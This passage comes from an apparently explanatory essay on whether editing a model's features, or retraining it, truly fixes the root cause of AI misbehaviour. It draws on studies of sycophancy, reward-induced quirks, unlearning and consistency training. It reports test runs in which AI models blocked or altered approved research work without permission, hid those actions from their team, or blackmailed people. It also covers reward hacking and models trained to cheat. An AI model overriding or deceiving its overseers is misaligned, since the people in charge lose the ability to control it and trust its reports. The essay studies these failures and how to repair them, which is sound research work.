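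Correcting the reward signals might prevent the same kind of flattery in the next model, but a different reward could still cause a different fault, which might pass through the same review. By DOE's definition, the root cause should cover "similar" incidents too. The wider the range of faults a developer wants to prevent, the more reason it has to look at how it reviews, tests and releases its models. The same reasoning applies to the goblins.

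The ranking of remedies also applies to AI development. Reminding staff to design rewards carefully is like retraining mechanics, because both rely on people remembering. A test that automatically blocks a release relies much less on memory, but it catches only the problem it tests for, such as sycophancy. Letting expert testers delay a release when something seems off can catch a wider range of problems, but it depends on their judgment. A developer would benefit from having both safeguards.

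Organizational causes are harder to test than training causes. OpenAI could retrain GPT-4o without the suspected reward signal, but it can't repeat its April 2025 review with a different process. It could apply a proposed new check to its past updates and see whether the check flags the sycophantic one without also flagging many harmless ones. But the check would pass this trial fairly easily, because its designers already know what went wrong.

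An investigator could go even further back, such as to competition between AI companies. One company can't correct that alone, but a government might be able to. A company that investigates itself may also stop too early, because blaming a reward signal is more comfortable than blaming the managers who approved a release. ICAO requires countries to have accident investigators who are independent of anyone who could interfere with their work. OpenAI investigated its own update, though it publicly called the decision to release it a mistake.

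## When does changing the feature count as a root-cause fix?

Changing a feature can be a root-cause fix for one finished model if the edit stops the behavior on every kind of prompt the model will get and later training doesn't bring the behavior back. It is rarely a root-cause fix for a developer's whole line of models, because the data or reward that produced the behavior in one model can produce it in the next. People who disagree about whether an edit is a real fix are often thinking of different systems, some of the single model and others of the whole line.

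### Three standards

Under one standard, a change is a root-cause fix if the behavior doesn't return in the same model. He et al. start from a developer who has seen a model misbehave and wants to know how to suppress the behavior and whether the suppression will last through later training. The developer doesn't need to know where the behavior came from. A stricter standard is of little use to someone who has downloaded a model's weights and can't change how its maker trains the next one.

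Developers who train one model after another usually want to keep the failure out of later models too. OpenAI wrote that its goblin investigation had produced tools to "fix behavior problems at their root", and it removed the reward as well as suppressing the word. Kutasov and colleagues describe a similar routine at Anthropic. Researchers guess at the root cause, test the guess, and look for a fix that also works on tests unlike the training material. They then apply the fix to a full-scale training run and watch for surprises.

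Whether later models meet this standard depends on how broadly the failure is described. According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail evaluation. Haiku 4.5 had trained on scenarios like the tests, but the models after it had not, so their zeros are better evidence. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in other situations. In one, a model working on an AI company's research project objects to an experiment, but its managers approve it anyway. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs, and Opus 4.8 did so in 5. Both told the team what they had done, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro hid it in 11 of 20 runs. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would bring out such failures, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. They do suggest,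 however, that Anthropic has fixed blackmail in the evaluation but not the broader problem of models overriding people they disagree with.

The strictest standard comes from *machine unlearning*, in which researchers try to remove the influence of particular training data from a finished model. Under this standard, the repaired model should resemble one that never trained on that data.

### Comparing edited models with retrained ones

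Developers may have to delete training data because of a privacy request, a licensing problem or an error. Retraining from scratch on the remaining data is expensive, so researchers have developed cheaper methods that edit the existing model. They usually judge these methods by comparing the edited model's predictions, right after the edit, with those of a retrained model. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, argue that matching predictions are not enough.

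The models they study turn an input x into a list of features φ(x), and a final layer then computes a weighted sum, f(x) = w · φ(x). Suppose two such models both output 1 for input A and 1 for input B:

| | Features of A | Features of B | Weights w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Model 2 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

Now we train the final layer on A alone, with a step that subtracts 0.5 × φ(A) from w. Model 1 then outputs 0.5 for A and still outputs 1 for B. Model 2 outputs 0.5 for both, because it represents A and B in the same way. Before the step, the two models gave the same outputs for A and B, so those outputs could not have revealed this difference. Dolgova and colleagues prove more generally that the more two models' features differ, the more their outputs can differ after one step.

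They also show that deleting data can require a model to learn something new. In their example, a model can classify inputs by an easy shortcut or by a subtler pattern. The shortcut works for every training example, but the pattern gives the wrong answer for one small group. That group has just enough influence to cancel out what the model could gain from the pattern, so a model trained on all the data learns only the shortcut. If the researchers delete the group and retrain, the model relies on the pattern, and the shortcut becomes negligible by comparison. An edit that only weakens existing features can't produce the retrained model, because the original never learned the pattern.

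Some unlearning methods also never reach the balance between shortcut and pattern that retraining produces. One of them trains the model on random labels for the deleted examples. If those examples were a share ε of the data, the shortcut ends up (1 − ε)/(2ε) times as strong as the pattern. For ε = 1%, the ratio is 49.5, whereas after retraining it approaches zero. Another method, gradient ascent, does reach the right balance, but it can take nearly as long as retraining.

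To see whether this matters in practice, Dolgova and colleagues trained small image classifiers on 100 categories, then tried to remove 20 of them with eight unlearning methods. Most of the methods did well on the standard measures, but none produced features close to those of the retrained models on images from the removed categories. The researchers then froze each model's features and trained a new final layer to identify flowers. The retrained models got 90.3% right, and models from the eight methods got between 75.5% and 89.7%. Accuracy was generally lower when more of the retrained models' features were missing. The method that scored 89.7% had hardly changed the original model's features, so its score doesn't show that the model had forgotten anything. For one method, putting the missing features back recovered most of the lost accuracy, while adding random features did not, which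 suggests that the missing features caused the loss.

The models were image classifiers, and the deleted images were not teaching them to misbehave. The comparison would also be expensive for a language model. Features vary between training runs, so the researchers used 20 models for each method. Few developers could retrain a large model even once for this purpose.

A model retrained without the data is the right target when the aim is to leave no trace of that data, as with a privacy request. It is sometimes the wrong target for misbehavior, because if something missing from training caused the failure, there is nothing to delete. For example, Kutasov and colleagues blame Claude's blackmail on a gap in safety training, and retraining Claude 4 without some of its data would have left that gap open. A suitable target would be a model that had also received the missing training, and several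 different additions could supply it.

Matching a model trained without the cause may also be too low a standard for a fix. GPT-OSS-20B often followed misleading hints even before He and colleagues trained it to cheat, so a fix that restored the original model exactly would keep that fault. In other cases the bad examples also teach something useful, which a model trained without them would lack. In the inoculation experiments, for example, models learned formatting from cheating solutions.

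### Five tests of a repair

A repair can fail in five ways, each of which suggests a test. The suppressed behavior may reach the output by a route the repair doesn't cover, appear on a kind of prompt nobody tried, return with further training, or arise again because its cause remains. The repair may also do so much damage that it replaces one failure with another.

| Test | Result that would fail it |
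|---|---|
| The feature carries nearly all of the effect | Much of the added misbehavior remains when researchers hold the feature at its level after clean training |
| The repair holds on prompts that resemble the training context | On such prompts, the repaired model misbehaves more often than a cleanly trained one |
| The repair survives further training | Misbehavior rises more than it does in a comparison model given the same training |
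| The repair does little other damage | An ability or a safeguard gets worse by more than a limit set in advance |
| The training cause has stopped acting or is contained | Another model trained in the same system acquires the behavior |

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) is relevant to the first four tests. It studies *consistency training*, a repair that teaches a model to give the same answer with and without a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". The researchers applied four versions to two small models, and all four made the models less likely to follow wrong hints.

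Earlier work had found that a few attention heads, which move information between tokens, carry the hint to the answer. After consistency training, resetting these heads to their values without the hint corrected between 60% and 91% of the remaining errors, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12%. Consistency training had therefore weakened the hint's effect without removing the mechanism. Editing the heads instead may not fix the problem fully either, since between 9% and 40% of the errors remained even after a complete reset.

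In training, the hint always came before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved it to the end of the prompt, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of the hint-following. The fault appeared here on prompts that differ from the corrective training, whereas in conditional misalignment it appears on prompts that resemble the bad training. A good set of test prompts should include both kinds.

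The test should also use many samples. If a model gives no bad answers in n independent samples, its true rate of bad answers could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). No bad answers in 100 samples is therefore compatible with a rate of 3%, which could mean thousands of bad answers a day from a popular assistant.

Further training can make a model worse even if it never had the fault, so the fair measure of relapse is

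relapse = (repaired model's rate after − before) − (comparison model's rate after − before).

Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned their repaired models on harmless instructions. In one of the two model families, hint-following rose in both the repaired models and the original. The repairs seemed to lose between 19% and 45% of their benefit, but after subtracting the original model's rise, the researchers could not distinguish any of the losses from chance.

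Their most important side effect was that hints naming the *right* answer lost about as much influence as wrong ones, so a user who corrects the model's mistake would also have less effect. A test that used only wrong hints would miss this. Tests of general ability can also miss damage to safeguards. *STR* (2026) cites experiments by Goyal and Daumé in which steering left general abilities and ordinary refusals intact but made the models easier to manipulate with adversarial prompts.

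Whether a fix addresses the training cause depends on what happens outside the repaired model. A developer can stop the cause by correcting the data or reward, or contain it by keeping its effects from spreading. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) studies cases in which fine-tuning on one behavior brings out another. Researchers could prevent this by training the model against the second behavior beforehand, but only if they already knew about the connection, so this kind of containment doesn't protect against undiscovered side effects.

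### An invented comparison

Suppose a company that services boilers fine-tunes an assistant on 8,000 old replies to customers. In 1,500 of them, a former employee recommended dangerous shortcuts that nobody had asked for. The finished assistant gives misaligned answers to 20% of questions that have nothing to do with boilers. The company tries three repairs on separate copies: ablating a persona feature in the weights, fine-tuning on good conversations, and repeating the original fine-tuning without the 1,500 replies.

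| Measurement | No repair | Feature edit | Benign fine-tuning | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | 20% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Misaligned answers when the question looks like a customer's email | 35% | 3% | 9% | 1% |
| Misaligned answers to ordinary questions after 2,000 unrelated training examples | not measured | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Boiler questions answered correctly | 82% | 80% | 81% | 74% |
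| Misaligned answers from the next model trained on the company's data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 1% |

The company decided in advance that a repair must remove at least 90% of the added misalignment and lose no more than 3 points of accuracy on boiler questions. On the other measurements, it allows 2 points more than the retrained model shows.

The bad replies added 19 percentage points of misalignment, and the feature edit removes 18 of them, or 95%. The edit also still works on questions that look like customers' emails. But further training raises the edited model's misalignment rate by 8 points, compared with 1 point for the retrained model. The relapse is therefore 7 points, and the edit fails the further-training test.

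Benign fine-tuning doesn't target a particular feature, so the closest equivalent of the first test is to measure how much of the added misalignment it removes, and it removes all of it. Its effect also survives further training, but it fails on the email format, where the assistant learned the behavior. Neither the edit nor the fine-tuning changes the 8,000 replies, and the next model trained on them is as misaligned as this one was before either change.

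Retraining does best on misalignment, but partly because the other two repairs are judged against the retrained model. If the company had overlooked 200 of the bad replies, all three repairs would look better than they are. Retraining fails only on accuracy, because the deleted replies contained the company's only advice on some old boilers. The company could probably solve this by having an engineer correct those replies instead of deleting them.

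The company could reasonably apply the feature edit tonight, because customers are using the assistant now, and replace it with a retrained model once the engineer has finished. If the company had sold copies of the edited assistant to other firms for further fine-tuning, the edit would have been a poor choice even as a temporary fix.

### Three real repairs

The same tests apply to three published repairs: OpenAI's instruction not to mention goblins (OpenAI; The Decoder), the BLOCK-EM penalty on 20 features (Ustaomeroglu and Qu), and Anthropic's training on scenarios that resemble the blackmail tests (Kutasov and colleagues).

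| Test | Goblin instruction | BLOCK-EM | Scenario training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature carries the effect | Unknown: OpenAI named no feature | Passes at first: 93% less misalignment after one pass | Unknown: nobody measured a feature before and after |
| Holds on prompts like the training context | Unknown: OpenAI published no rates | Unknown: the test prompts were general ones | Mixed: blackmail nearly stopped, but misbehavior continued in unfamiliar situations |
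| Survives further training | Unknown: the instruction leaves the weights as they were | Fails: misalignment reached about 32% in one longer run | Unknown for the scenarios alone |
| Little other damage | Probably passes: it also restricts talk of other animals | Mostly passes: 2.7 points more incoherence | Doubtful: the blackmail tests became less informative |
| Cause stopped or contained | Fails alone: OpenAI separately removed the reward and filtered the data | Fails: the bad advice stays in use by design | Partly passes: it fills only part of the gap in safety training |

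None of the three passes every test, and many of the tests have not been run. The goblin instruction is the weakest root-cause fix, but OpenAI used it only as a stopgap for a model already in training and corrected the reward for later models. BLOCK-EM does best on the internal mechanism, but the 20 features carried nearly all of the effect in a short training run and much less in a longer one. A mediation result therefore applies only to the amount of training that produced it.

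The scenario training changed what the model learned, yet Kutasov and colleagues still worried that it would "narrowly fix the symptom without addressing the underlying problem". Changing the training can evidently be as superficial a fix as changing a feature. The researchers also point out that training a model on situations like those in a test makes the test worse at detecting the problem, whether or not the problem has gone away.

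### The case for feature edits

Bad training can affect a finished model's replies only through the weights, so the right change to the weights deals with everything in that model that can still cause harm. Calling the data the "real" cause gives priority to a past event, which no one can undo, over the weights that produce the misbehavior now. It also raises the question of why we should stop at the data, which had causes of its own.

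Retraining is also slow and sometimes impossible. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI traced the goblins to a reward. Many people who run open models have neither the original data nor the computing power to repeat the training. They may have to keep an edit in place for as long as they use the model, but a permanent edit can work well, just as a lifelong diet can control phenylketonuria.

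### The case against

Editing a feature in one model fixes only that model, and developers replace their models every few months. If the boiler-service company edits each new assistant but leaves the 1,500 bad replies in the training data, it will have to find the right feature again each time, and the next assistant may produce the same answers through a different internal mechanism. Accident investigators usually define a root cause as something whose correction prevents similar incidents, so these repeated edits do not count as a root-cause fix.

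A test that finds no problem can also be misleading, as it was for the conditionally misaligned models that Dubiński and colleagues trained. An edit that removes the visible part of a problem may make the rest harder to find. OpenAI found the reward because goblins were so common in answers from the Nerdy personality. If the company had suppressed the word after GPT-5.1, that pattern would not have appeared, and the reward might have stayed in use and encouraged a more serious habit.

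### Naming the system

Much of this dispute disappears once both sides say what they are trying to fix. Suppose a hospital uses one fixed copy of a model to summarize patients' notes. If editing a feature corrects the misbehavior across a large and varied set of such notes and does no other damage, the edit is a root-cause fix for that system. The training data can't affect the hospital's copy again, so people who favor retraining have no reason to object.

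If a company publishes a model's weights for others to fine-tune, the system includes whatever those people do next. An edit then also has to survive further training, and the refusals that returned in Glass and colleagues' edited models suggest that many edits would not. It also matters more how closely the edited model resembles a retrained one, because initially invisible differences in their features can emerge when training resumes. Even a successful edit to one model is not enough to fix a developer's whole line of models unless the developer also stops or contains the training cause.

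A developer can make almost any repair count as a root-cause fix by defining the system narrowly enough, such as one model on one set of prompts. Accident investigators face a similar temptation to blame the mechanic and look no further. A reasonable rule is that the system should include everything the developer controls and expects to use again. For OpenAI or Anthropic, that includes the data and rewards for the next model. People still disagree about where to draw the line, and experiments can't settle it because it is a judgment about responsibility.

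People can also agree on the system and still disagree about what counts as the same failure. Someone who wanted Claude to stop blackmailing people in Anthropic's tests can consider the problem fixed. But anyone who saw the blackmail as one example of a model overriding the people in charge of it will conclude from Opus 4.6's 13 unauthorized interventions that the cause is still there, or that another cause has similar effects. Nobody has yet traced those interventions to anything in training.

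The hardest disagreement is over how much testing is enough. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can't rule out situations in which Claude would take harmful action on its own. A developer who needs to release a model will accept some of this risk, but a critic who thinks undiscovered failures could be catastrophic may not accept the same test results, however large the sample.
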